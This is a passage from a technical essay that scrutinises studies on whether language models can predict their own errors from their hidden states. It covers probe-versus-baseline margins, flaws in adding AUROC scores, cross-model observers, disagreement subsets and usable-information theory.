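The remainder grew because sBERT lost more than the probe did, 25.06 points compared with 18.42. A classifier that has learned how often the model succeeds on each kind of fact has little basis for a prediction when every kind is new. The probe lost this information too, but evidently had other information to use. Seo and colleagues conclude that the use of model-side information becomes "more activated" when the question is less informative.

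That can't be quite right for ParaRel, where the training questions were the same in both tests. The probe had learned nothing new about the model, and the model had not changed. A simpler explanation is that accuracy can't exceed 100%. On familiar subjects, sBERT scored 82.61, so a probe could beat it by at most 17.39 points. On unfamiliar subjects, sBERT scored 57.55, so a probe could beat it by up to 42.45. The probe achieved 35% of the possible gain on familiar subjects and 30% on unfamiliar ones, so by this measure its advantage shrank slightly.

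Medical statisticians know this problem well. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, call it a paradox that a new risk marker can be clearly informative and still barely raise the AUROC, especially if the existing markers already predict well. Remainders measured against different baselines are therefore not directly comparable.

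### Other datasets and a larger model

Seo and colleagues refined three more datasets and repeated everything on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3. For HotpotQA, they removed the comparison questions. For Mintaka, they removed yes-or-no and numerical questions, then trained on books, films, music and sports and tested on history, geography, politics and video games. They built the third dataset, Explain, from the names in Mintaka and divided its subjects the same way. Each question has the form "Please give me an explanation about" someone or something, and an AI grader marks an answer correct only if it contains no factual errors.

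| Dataset | Model | sBERT, original | Probe, original | Remainder | sBERT, refined | Probe, refined | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 8B | 82.61 | 88.76 | 6.15 | 57.55 | 70.34 | 12.79 |
| ParaRel | 70B | 85.98 | 89.88 | 3.90 | 53.29 | 68.66 | 15.37 |
| HotpotQA | 8B | 70.14 | 80.58 | 10.44 | 55.37 | 73.17 | 17.80 |
| HotpotQA | 70B | 63.78 | 74.41 | 10.63 | 54.56 | 69.42 | 14.86 |
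| Mintaka | 8B | 66.67 | 77.09 | 10.42 | 61.62 | 72.79 | 11.17 |
| Mintaka | 70B | 65.75 | 76.43 | 10.68 | 58.77 | 71.03 | 12.26 |
| Explain | 8B | 69.40 | 84.68 | 15.28 | 61.89 | 68.55 | 6.66 |
| Explain | 70B | 67.69 | 83.69 | 16.00 | 57.71 | 66.58 | 8.87 |

Three of these remainders differ from those printed in the paper, because the printed ones do not match the paper's own scores. For Mintaka and the 8B model, the paper gives 8.54, but 77.09 minus 66.67 is 10.42. For HotpotQA and the 8B model, it gives 12.21, apparently after subtracting the AQE for HaluEval instead of HotpotQA. For ParaRel and the 70B model, it gives 2.90 instead of 3.90. The correction matters most on Mintaka, where the 8B model's remainder grows by less than one point after refinement, rather than the 2.6 points implied by the printed figures.

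The results are similar for the larger model. On the original ParaRel questions, sBERT matches 90% of the 70B probe's lead over guessing. On the other three original datasets, it matches 53% to 66% for the two models. These figures support the paper's main criticism of earlier work, that a high AUROC on such datasets is poor evidence of self-knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* (2026), a version of the paper listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, makes the stronger claim that existing methods "rely heavily on benchmark hacking". The subtraction can't establish this, because it shows only that question-side information would have been enough for most of the score, and a probe could have reached the same predictions in another way.

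Explain is the one dataset where the remainder shrank. On unfamiliar subjects, the 8B probe lost 16.13 points and sBERT only 7.51, so the remainder fell by more than half. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that hidden-state methods generalize poorly to long answers. The original remainder of about 15 points may also have been too large. Only the name varies from one question to the next, so the subject's fame is an obvious clue, and sBERT was chosen because it should contain little information about the names. The AQE would then leave out much of what a baseline with Wikipedia page views could predict.

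The choice of score also matters. Seo and colleagues report that their trends also hold for plain accuracy, but on HotpotQA they do not. For the 8B model, removing the comparison questions lowers the remainder in accuracy from 2.99 points to 0.28 but raises the remainder in AUROC from 10.44 to 17.80. On the refined questions, the probe is 76.31% accurate, sBERT 76.03% and the majority baseline 70.87%.

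sBERT's two scores on those questions are also hard to reconcile. A classifier that beats this majority baseline by five points should have an AUROC of at least 59, unless it ranks the questions on either side of its cutoff worse than chance would. The published AUROC is 55.37. If the true value is nearer 59, the largest remainder in the table drops from 17.80 to about 14.

### Scores that don't add up

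The subtraction relies on Seo and colleagues' earlier assumption that the probe's score is roughly the sum of a question-side score and a model-side score. AUROC scores don't add this way, because a random predictor scores 50 and two of them would add up to a perfect 100. Taken literally as an AUROC, the model-side score on ParaRel would be 6.15, which is far worse than guessing.

Measuring every score from 50 removes this absurdity and leaves the remainder unchanged. But points above guessing don't add either, because each further point is harder to gain as the score nears 100. The bell-curve conversion used earlier for page views gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that the question-side and model-side information each produce a score that fits its assumptions, and that the two scores are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. The squared distances between the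 curves then add:

$$d_{\text{probe}}^2 = d_Q^2 + d_M^2.$$

For the 8B model on familiar ParaRel subjects, sBERT's AUROC of 82.61 corresponds to a $d_Q$ of 1.33, and the probe's 88.76 corresponds to a $d_{\text{probe}}$ of 1.72. The resulting $d_M$ is 1.09, so the model-side information alone would give an AUROC of about 78. On unfamiliar subjects, the same calculation gives about 69.

By simple subtraction, the model's contribution doubled when the subjects changed, but by this calculation it fell. The same reversal occurs on HotpotQA and Mintaka, and for both sizes of model. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, so 78 and 69 are rough values. But the calculation keeps the paper's assumption that the two kinds of information are separate and changes only how they combine. The growth of the remainder is therefore weak evidence that probes draw more on self-knowledge when shortcuts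 are missing. The calculation is more favorable to the original result on familiar subjects, where a remainder of 6 points could understate a substantial model-side signal.

### One marginal contribution

Seo and colleagues present AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds to the payoff, averaged over every order in which the players could join. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the players can be the inputs to a predictor and the payoff can be a measure of how well it predicts.

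With only two players, question-side information $Q$ and model-side information $M$, there are two possible orders. If $v$ is the score that a set of inputs achieves, the Shapley value of the model-side information is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(M) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(Q, M) - v(Q)\big].$$

AQE supplies only the right-hand bracket, which is what the model-side information adds when the question is already included. Seo and colleagues say that they compute a marginal contribution, but a single marginal contribution lacks the property that makes Shapley values attractive, which is that the players' shares add up to the total. The left-hand bracket requires the score of the model-side information alone, and nobody knows how to isolate that information in a hidden state.

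The missing half could be large. If the model-side information alone scored 70 on the original ParaRel questions, the left-hand bracket would be 20 and the right-hand one 6.15, so the model's Shapley share would be about 13 points, more than twice the remainder.

A full Shapley calculation would still not solve the problem. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that Shapley values and the simpler method of leaving one input out both give distorted results when inputs are correlated. It also questions why importance should be additive, since inputs can interact. For example, a weak internal signal of confidence might mean something different on a yes-or-no question than on an open one.

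The right-hand bracket also needs a predictor that makes full use of both kinds of information, and a probe on the hidden state might not capture something that sBERT does. On the refined HotpotQA questions, an 8B probe that also received the model's output probabilities was about half a point less accurate than sBERT, which would give the model negative self-awareness. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* describes the usual alternative in medicine, which is to add the new marker to the old ones and see whether the combined prediction improves.

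### Errors in both directions

A weak embedding network makes the question's share look too small. sBERT may place two questions close together even though one is clearly harder, and any information about difficulty that it misses is attributed to the model. A stronger text classifier, such as a fine-tuned encoder, could shrink every remainder in the table without any change to the target model.

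Overlap has the opposite effect. Suppose a model has learned every science fact in a test and none of the history facts. The sBERT classifier would learn from the training labels that science answers are right and history answers are wrong, and would then predict perfectly. The AQE would be 100 and the remainder zero, even if the model's hidden states also encoded perfectly whether it knows each answer.

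Seo and colleagues rule this out by defining the two parts as independent. A question's subject is the same for every model, but how well a model answers questions on that subject depends on the model, and the sBERT classifier learns this from that model's labels. The AQE therefore changes with the target model. On the original HotpotQA questions it is 70.14 for the 8B model and 63.78 for the 70B model, although sBERT's input text is the same for both. Holding out whole subjects removes much of this overlap, so the refined datasets are more useful than the originals for this purpose.

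One of these errors makes the remainder too large and the other makes it too small. Nobody has measured either, so the model's self-knowledge could be greater or less than the remainder.

### Confidence in a single word

Some of the paper's better evidence for model-side information doesn't depend on the subtraction. Seo and colleagues told the target model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. They reasoned that a single number can hold little information about a question's subject or format, and that a one-word limit stops the model from opening with a safe word such as "The". When asked about the novel *Breaking Dawn*, LLaMA-3-8B tended to begin by repeating the title, but with the one-word limit its most likely first token was the start of "Twilight", the name of the series.

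On the original ParaRel questions, this confidence score had an AUROC of 69.23 for the 8B model, far below the probe's 88.76. On unfamiliar subjects, it scored 73.12, compared with 70.34 for the probe. It also outperformed the probe on the refined versions of HotpotQA and Mintaka for both model sizes, but did worse than the probe on Explain.

A score that holds up when the subjects change probably doesn't depend on having learned which subjects the model is good at, but it may still reflect the question. Any model tends to be more confident when few answers are plausible, and probably also when the name is famous. Seo and colleagues treat confidence as almost purely model-side information, but they give no AQE for it because they consider a single number too compressed for their method.

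### What Seo and colleagues concede

Seo and colleagues call AQE "approximate" because it assumes that a hidden state divides neatly into two parts, which they do not claim is strictly true. They adopt the assumption because earlier researchers found that some properties correspond to directions in a model's hidden states, including a truthfulness direction that makes answers more truthful when added. They also acknowledge that AQE stays above 50 after refinement, and infer that the datasets contain shortcuts they have not found.

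They limit their conclusions to quick recall of facts and warn against extending them to planning or multi-step reasoning. For long answers, they advise great caution with any result based on confidence or hidden states. These limits are reasonable but do not address the problem of adding AUROC scores or the overlap between what a question is about and what a model knows.

They defend using sBERT by arguing that it is too small to contain information about which facts the target model has learned. A larger outside network would estimate a question's difficulty better, but it would also have learned many of the same facts from similar text. If it then predicted the target model's errors as well as the probe did, the reason could be that it estimated difficulty well from the question or that it lacked many of the same facts as the target model.

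## Another language model as the outside observer

The embedding network that Seo and colleagues used as their outside observer stores few facts, and small text classifiers such as DeBERTa don't store many more. A second language model about as large as the target model is a much stronger observer. It has trained on much of the same text, so its hidden states can reflect that one opera is famous and another obscure, and it can also learn from the target model's record of right and wrong answers. But it has no access to the target's hidden states, so a target model with privileged knowledge of its own correctness should still predict its own errors better than this observer can.

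Researchers either fine-tune the second model to output a prediction, or leave it unchanged and train a probe on its hidden states using the target's correctness labels. Either way, they can build a predictor from the target model by the same method. This removes most of the mismatch in size and training that complicated comparisons with smaller networks.

### Two large models and one exam

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned language models to predict target models' results on MMLU, a multi-subject exam. The target models answered in free text, and an AI judge with the answer key graded their answers. The predictor's prompt named the target model, gave the exam question without the answer, and asked whether the target would respond correctly. The predictor's score was the probability it assigned to "yes". Training used close to 10,000 questions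 and testing about 3,500.

Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two models of nearly equal size, on their own records and on each other's. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

Those two accuracies can't support the conclusion. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would be about 78.3% accurate, slightly better than either model. Two predictors that had learned nothing would also have tied. The AUROCs in the paper's appendix are more informative.

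| Target model | Always "right" | Llama predicts | Qwen predicts | Llama's AUROC | Qwen's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 78.3% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5% | 82.8% | 83.1% | 0.732 | 0.763 |

Both models have AUROCs around 0.75, so they clearly learned something about which questions the targets get wrong. The paper calls them "roughly equally good". That is a fair description of Llama's results, where the outsider is ahead by 0.006, but not of Qwen's results, where Qwen is ahead by 0.031.

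The results are very different if the predictor also sees the target's answer. Qwen then predicted Llama's results with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama scored 0.788 on its own results. An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), also found that Mistral models often judged LLaMA models' answers better than the LLaMA models did. These results are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because a stronger model can check the answer against what it has learned, an advantage it loses when the answer is hidden.

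### Separating strength from self-knowledge

Qwen2.5-72B, the stronger of the two models here, leads on both targets, but its lead is five times as large when it predicts its own errors. A stronger model may be better at predicting any model's errors, even without seeing the answer, but strength alone should produce about the same lead on both targets.

One can turn this into a number. Let $A_{T,O}$ be the AUROC of observer $O$ on target $T$. For models 1 and 2, the sum of their advantages on their own results is

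$$S = (A_{1,1} - A_{1,2}) + (A_{2,2} - A_{2,1}).$$

If model 2 is a better observer in general, this advantage lowers the first bracket and raises the second by the same amount, so it cancels, leaving only how well suited each model is to predicting its own errors in particular. Xiao and colleagues published enough AUROCs to calculate $S$ for three pairs of models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* provides a fourth pair, Anthropic's models A and B.

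| Pair | First model's advantage on itself | Second model's advantage on itself | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B | −0.006 | +0.031 | +0.025 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | −0.007 | +0.018 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.042 | −0.032 | +0.010 |
| Anthropic's A and B | 0.000 | +0.026 | +0.026 |

The sum is positive for every pair, but it is small, at most 0.013 per model, and noisy. With about 3,500 test questions, each of the AUROCs from Xiao and colleagues has a standard error of roughly 0.01, and Qwen2.5-7B's score for predicting itself is 0.719 in one of their tables and 0.730 in another. No single pair is convincing, but four positive sums out of four hint that models have a slight edge in predicting their own errors, which the paper's conclusion does not mention. Still, in the paper's three pairs, picking the better observer mattered more than picking the target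 itself as the observer.

Results are similarly mixed for kinds of self-prediction other than predicting correctness. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tested whether models can predict or explain their own behavior. A stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behavior better than Llama could, but on one task Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage on their own behavior.

### Learning from eight records at once

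An outside observer can also be trained on the records of models other than the target. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models together, with the model's name in each prompt. It then predicted Llama3.1-8B's results from the question alone with an AUROC of 0.781. Qwen3-8B scored 0.735 when trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record, and Llama3.1-8B scored 0.728 when trained to predict its own results.

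An outside model with a longer history beat the target model by 0.053, more than any self-advantage in the table above. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain from the extra records to overlap in the questions that language models get right. However, the comparison was uneven because they gave the eight records only to Qwen3-8B. Llama might have gained just as much from them, in which case the comparison with the target would return to its original result.

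### Probes on a peer's hidden states

Ashuach and colleagues avoid the doubts that fine-tuning raises by leaving every model unchanged. They give the same question to the target and to each observer model, and take the hidden state at the question's last token from every fifth layer. For each layer of each model, they train a logistic regression on these states to predict whether the target answers correctly. They then average each model's AUROC over layers and subtract the best observer's average from the target's.

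The main targets were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and each also served as an observer of the other two. A fourth observer, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is an embedding model of similar size that doesn't answer questions. The factual questions came from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (without its supporting passages), and the math questions came from MATH and GSM1K. The differences on the full test sets were as follows, with positive numbers favoring the target's own hidden states.

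| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |

Only Gemma's errors are clearly easier to predict from its own hidden states than from another model's, and only on factual questions. For the other two models, another model's hidden states predict errors about as well as their own or slightly better. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network gave similar results.

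Ashuach and colleagues don't count Gemma's lead as self-knowledge, because Gemma's states also tend to be the best for predicting the other models' errors. Their concern is reasonable, but the cancellation used above applies here too. On TriviaQA, Gemma's own probe beats its best observer by 0.018, while Gemma as an observer only ties with Llama's own probe and beats Qwen's by 0.010. When Gemma is paired with either model on the three factual datasets, the lower bound on the sum ranges from 0.008 to 0.019. These are lower bounds because the table compares each target with its best observer, which may not be the other model in the pair. The full test sets therefore also show a slight advantage in predicting a model's own errors, about as large as the results from the fine-tuned models suggested.

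### Models that fail together

An outside model does so well partly because language models tend to get the same questions wrong. In the study by Ashuach and colleagues, pairs of models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 80% of TriviaQA, 77% of Mintaka and 83% of HotpotQA questions, which are factual, and on 82% of GSM1K and 72% of MATH questions, which are mathematical. If two models each answered 60% of questions correctly and their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$.

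*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports how well this overlap predicts a target model's failures. A predictor based on the consensus of other models had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the target's hidden states and 0.60 to 0.75 for a baseline based on each question's difficulty. A consensus predictor takes a lot of compute because it has to run several other models, but the result shows that most failures in that study were shared.

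An observer can seem to predict a target's errors well just because the two models tend to get the same questions right, which complicates the search for privileged knowledge. Suppose the target gets half the questions right, and the observer is also right on 80% of those and also wrong on 80% of the rest. Suppose too that the observer's hidden state reveals perfectly whether the observer itself will be right, and reveals nothing else. A probe on that state would still predict the target's correctness with an AUROC of 0.80, by the same arithmetic as the popularity flag in the first section.

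A tie between target and observer therefore has at least two explanations. Perhaps neither model has privileged knowledge, and both hidden states reflect how hard the question is. Or perhaps both models do, and the observer's information about its own success acts as a proxy for the target's. Ashuach and colleagues call this second possibility masking.

### Questions on which the models disagree

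To tell the two apart, Ashuach and colleagues score the probes only on questions where the target was right and the observer wrong, or the reverse. This disagreement subset, as they call it, contains 1,588 to 2,320 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions, depending on the pair of models. They train the probes on all kinds of question. A probe trained only on the subset could have learned to predict whether the observer would be right and then reverse that prediction.

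In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* had already compared Anthropic's models A and B on the questions that only one of them got right, 650 for A and 826 for B. The paper also repeated its test of cross-trained predictors on just those questions, and the results were similar to those on the full set.

On the disagreement subsets, the differences between the target's own probe and the best observer's were:

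| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

All nine factual differences are now positive, and Ashuach and colleagues report that they are statistically significant with both logistic regression and the small neural network. None of the mathematical differences is statistically significant. The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge about facts but not about mathematics.

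The paper describes the factual advantage as "∼5%", which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. The average difference in the table is 0.022, or about two points. The 5% is the share of the best observer's remaining error that the target's own probe removes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{observer}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{observer}}}.$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of the remaining error. The remaining error is therefore 0.50, which puts the observer's AUROC at about 0.50 and that of Gemma's own probe at about 0.53. The same calculation for all nine factual cases gives AUROCs between about 0.48 and 0.56 for the observers and between about 0.50 and 0.57 for the targets' own probes. On the questions where it matters which model is answering, a probe on the target's own hidden states is barely better than guessing.

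Averaging over layers lowers the scores because it includes early layers that contain little useful information. At the best layer, the differences on TriviaQA rise to 0.081 for Gemma, 0.030 for Llama and 0.039 for Qwen, but the models' own probes still reach only about 0.53 to 0.59.

The best-layer figures come from a version of the experiment that adds a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and an observer. The smaller models still had advantages on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, though the larger model might have been expected to erase them by representing every question better. The gains on Mintaka became less consistent. On the disagreement subsets, Qwen-3-32B's advantage as a target, averaged over layers, was 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, and it had none on Mintaka. On the full factual sets, the best observer predicted Qwen-3-32B's errors slightly better than Qwen-3-32B's own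 probe did.

### A signal that points the wrong way

The disagreement subset removes the benefit that an observer gets from agreement, but it goes further and turns that benefit into a handicap. Every question in the subset that the observer answered correctly is one that the target got wrong. For any score at all, then,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{target}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{observer's own success}}.$$

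A probe trained on all the questions will learn to use the observer's information about its own success, because this helps 80% of the time. On the subset, the observer succeeds exactly when the target fails, so using this information makes the predictions worse. Suppose two equally good models each have a weak signal about their own success, and the target's own probe scores an AUROC of 0.53 on the subset. An observer's probe that relies on the observer's equally strong signal then scores 0.47. The gap of 0.06 is twice the 0.03 that the target's signal adds over chance.

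Some of the published gap probably arises in this way, since the best observer falls slightly below 0.50 in a couple of the factual cases. This is a strong objection to the size of the gap, but a weaker one to the claim that privileged knowledge exists. The observer's signal can mislead the probe only if the observer has some private information about itself, so even a gap that came entirely from inverted signals would mean that some model had privileged knowledge, though not necessarily the target.

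Difficulty can mislead a probe on the subset too. If $p_T$ and $p_O$ are the chances that the target and the observer answer a given question correctly, and their errors on that question are independent, then the log-odds that the target is the one that got it right are

$$\ln\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} - \ln\frac{p_O}{1-p_O}.$$

Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. When it affects them unequally, the result can be strange. In an invented example, a target gets 80% of 1,000 easy questions and 20% of 1,000 hard ones right, and a stronger observer gets 95% and 25% right. The models' expected disagreements are:

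| | Only the target right | Only the observer right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 190 |
| Hard | 150 | 200 |

A probe that only ranks easy questions above hard ones has an AUROC of 0.80 for the target on the full set. On the disagreements, its AUROC is 0.36, because most of the questions that only the target got right are hard.

Something like this seems to have happened with Llama on MATH. Its own probe and the best observer's both scored about 0.73 on the full set but only about 0.4 on the disagreement subset. On such a subset, a probe can score worse than another because it detects difficulty too well. The factual scores stay close to 0.50, so the distortion there is probably milder, but even a mild distortion could affect a difference of only two points.

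### The defense and the embedding model

In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues respond to the related objection that the disagreement subset contains harder, borderline questions, on which hidden states might change in a way that happens to suit the target's own probe. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe alike, but they report that the observers' probes get substantially worse while the target's own probe keeps a significant advantage.

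The scores support that reply only weakly. On TriviaQA, Gemma's own probe fell by about 0.22 between the full set and the subset, and the best observer's fell by about 0.23, so both lost nearly all of their advantage over guessing. The reply depends on the 0.016 difference between those losses, and it doesn't account for the inverted signal, which would also lower the observer's score more than Gemma's.

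The embedding model is a better test of whether inverted signals explain the gap. Qwen3-Embedding-8B never answers questions, so it has no successes of its own to represent and no correctness labels that could disagree with the target's. Its subsets must therefore come from disagreements between the language models. If inverted signals accounted for the whole gap, the target's own probe should have no advantage over this observer. The differences in the table are relative to the best observer, including the embedding model, and the target's probe had an advantage in all nine factual cases.

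That is the paper's most persuasive result for privileged knowledge, but it isn't conclusive. The embedding model began as a Qwen3 language model and may still contain signs of which facts such a model has stored. Its later training, on matching texts by meaning, could also have discarded details that help to predict errors, which would make it a weaker observer for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. On the full factual sets, the embedding model was only slightly worse than the targets' own probes.

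A cleaner check would score the probes on questions where two other models agree, whether or not the target agrees with them. Selecting questions this way would not force an observer to be right exactly when the target is wrong. Nobody has published this comparison for the same models and datasets.

### Where in the model the advantage appears

Ashuach and colleagues also measured the gap on the disagreement subset layer by layer. On factual questions, the gap is about zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive from around layer 10 to 15, and keeps growing towards the end of the model. Early layers mostly encode the wording of the question, which is the same for every model. The later rise fits Cheang and colleagues' account of factual recall, in which attention in the middle layers carries information about the subject to the last token. A model that has stored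 the fact and one that hasn't should start to differ at about that point.

The pattern fits privileged knowledge well, but it doesn't rule out an inflated gap. The observer also recalls facts in its own middle layers, so its misleading signal about its own success should grow with depth too. Plotting the embedding model alone against the target at each layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

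On MATH, the gap is close to zero at every depth, and on GSM1K the observers are ahead at most depths. The MATH result is more reliable because each pair has 2,519 to 2,967 disagreements. GSM1K has only 142 to 216 per pair, too few to detect a two-point advantage, so its results are unstable. For example, adding Qwen-3-32B as an observer changed Qwen2.5-7B's gap on GSM1K from −0.060 to −0.173.

Ashuach and colleagues infer that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which is available to any model, rather than on what a particular model has stored. Gemma's results on MATH support this. On questions where Gemma and a peer model disagreed, the probe on Gemma and the best probe on an observer model both scored about 0.66, so an observer could predict fairly well which of the two models would be right.

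Another possible explanation is the timing of the measurement. On factual questions, the models had at most 32 tokens for their answers, so most of the relevant recall had to happen close to the hidden state that the probe reads. On mathematics, they could write up to 2,048 tokens of working after that state. Whether a model will make a mistake midway through a long derivation may not yet be determined when it finishes reading the problem, in which case neither its own hidden states nor another model's could reveal the mistake in advance. The MATH result is good evidence that the prefill state holds no special information about success, but it doesn't show whether such information appears once the model has started to work.

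## What a margin over the baseline shows

Every text-only baseline described so far could have been stronger. Kazei's leaves out popularity, and even a second language model can improve with a longer record of the target's successes and failures. In theory, the best possible baseline captures everything the question reveals. No probe can outperform that baseline, so it can't be used to isolate a lead that must come from the model.

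### The baseline that always wins

If the target model decodes at temperature zero, the same question always produces the same answer and the same grade, so the correctness label is a fixed function of the question. A text-only predictor with unlimited data and computing power could learn this function exactly, for example by storing every question with its label. Its AUROC would be 1, so no probe could have a positive margin over it.

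Sampling at a higher temperature changes the argument only a little. Chance now affects the label, so no predictor is perfect. But the model's probability of answering a given question correctly is still a fixed function of the question, and no prediction made before the answer begins can do better than one based on that probability. The model computes the prefill state from the prompt alone, so that state can't contain anything about the label that an unlimited reader couldn't work out from the prompt.

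Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument about grammar. Researchers had trained probes to find parts of speech in BERT's hidden states, and had taken their success as a sign of what BERT had learned. Pimentel and colleagues replied with a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality. For a label $Y$, a text $Q$ and a hidden state $h(Q)$ computed from the text,

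$$I(Y; h(Q)) \le I(Y; Q),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They concluded that a perfect probe would reveal something about language and nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show how far real probes are from this ideal. In eleven languages, they compared BERT's vector for each word in context with a fixed vector that ignores the context. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information, because each one also identifies the word. But the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of the languages, and they attribute this to the limited training data.

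A measured margin therefore shows how much easier it is to predict correctness from the hidden states than from the text, with a particular classifier and amount of data. It does not measure the difference in how much information the two contain.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define this idea precisely in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In the classical sense, the messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the originals, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they contain almost no information that someone with ordinary computers could use.

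Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ that the observer may use, such as all linear classifiers. They start with the lowest average surprise that any of these predictors can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the actual label $y$ after seeing the input $x$. The usable information in $X$ is the amount by which seeing it lowers the surprise:

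$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor sees no input.

In the invented popularity example from the first section, the model got half the questions right, so a predictor without any input can only predict 50%, and its average surprise is 1 bit. A predictor with the popularity flag predicts 80% or 20%, which lowers the average surprise to 0.72 bits, so the flag provides 0.28 bits of usable information. A word-count classifier given only the entities' names, none of which appeared in its training questions, gets 0 bits from them, although anyone could look up how famous each name is.

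If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and an unlimited predictor given only the question does at least as well as one given only the model's activations. With a narrower set, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. Similarly, a language model's layers turn a name in the question into a vector from which a linear classifier may be able to tell whether the name is famous, and perhaps whether the model has stored the relevant fact.

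The definition assumes the observer finds the best predictor in the set, which may not happen in real studies with a few hundred or a few thousand labels. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more complex sets of predictors. A margin on a small dataset therefore also depends on which input is easier to learn from, and this puts word counts at a disadvantage.

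The theory also leaves the researcher to decide how much computation the outside observer may do before the classifier starts. A linear classifier needs numbers, and a question can be converted to numbers in many ways, from word counts to the hidden states of another large model. Each way does some of the computation in advance, so using the same classifier for the probe and the baseline isn't enough to make them equal.

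Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a process counts as introspection only if it yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A person who reads a thermometer to find out whether he has a fever is not introspecting, since anyone else could read it too.

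For correctness prediction, this rule excludes the enormous table of labels, and also an observer that uses more compute than the probe by running a copy of the target model and checking its answer. Under this rule, a tie between a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model and a small encoder would be strong evidence against privileged knowledge. If the probe lost to a 32-billion-parameter observer, that would be much weaker evidence. The rule fits only approximately, because Song and colleagues are concerned with what a model can report about itself, while a probe is a tool that outsiders attach to it. Their definition also doesn't settle whether to count the resources used to train the observer.

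### Positive, zero and negative margins

A positive margin may mean only that the baseline is weak. Gottesman and Geva's probe predicted the accuracy of Vicuna 13B's biographies much better than raw page views did, but barely better than a thresholded logarithm of page views, with the same model and probe in both comparisons.

A margin of zero is just as easy to misread, because it doesn't show that the hidden state lacks information about which facts the model has stored. The hidden state might contain a complete record of those facts, but if they are mostly the famous ones, page views will predict the model's errors nearly as well. Errors that models share can also make model-side information harder to detect, which is why Ashuach and colleagues used disagreement subsets.

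A representation can contain information that the baseline lacks even when the margin is negative. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical representation that records a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Such cases are rare, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a baseline that uses only the word.

The same can happen with correctness. For example, we can add a hypothetical internal signal to the popularity flag, which has an AUROC of 0.80. Regardless of popularity, the signal is "right" for 70% of the questions the model gets right and "wrong" for 70% of those it gets wrong.

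| Predictor | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity flag | 0.80 | 80% |
| Internal signal | 0.70 | 70% |
| Both | 0.86 | 80% |

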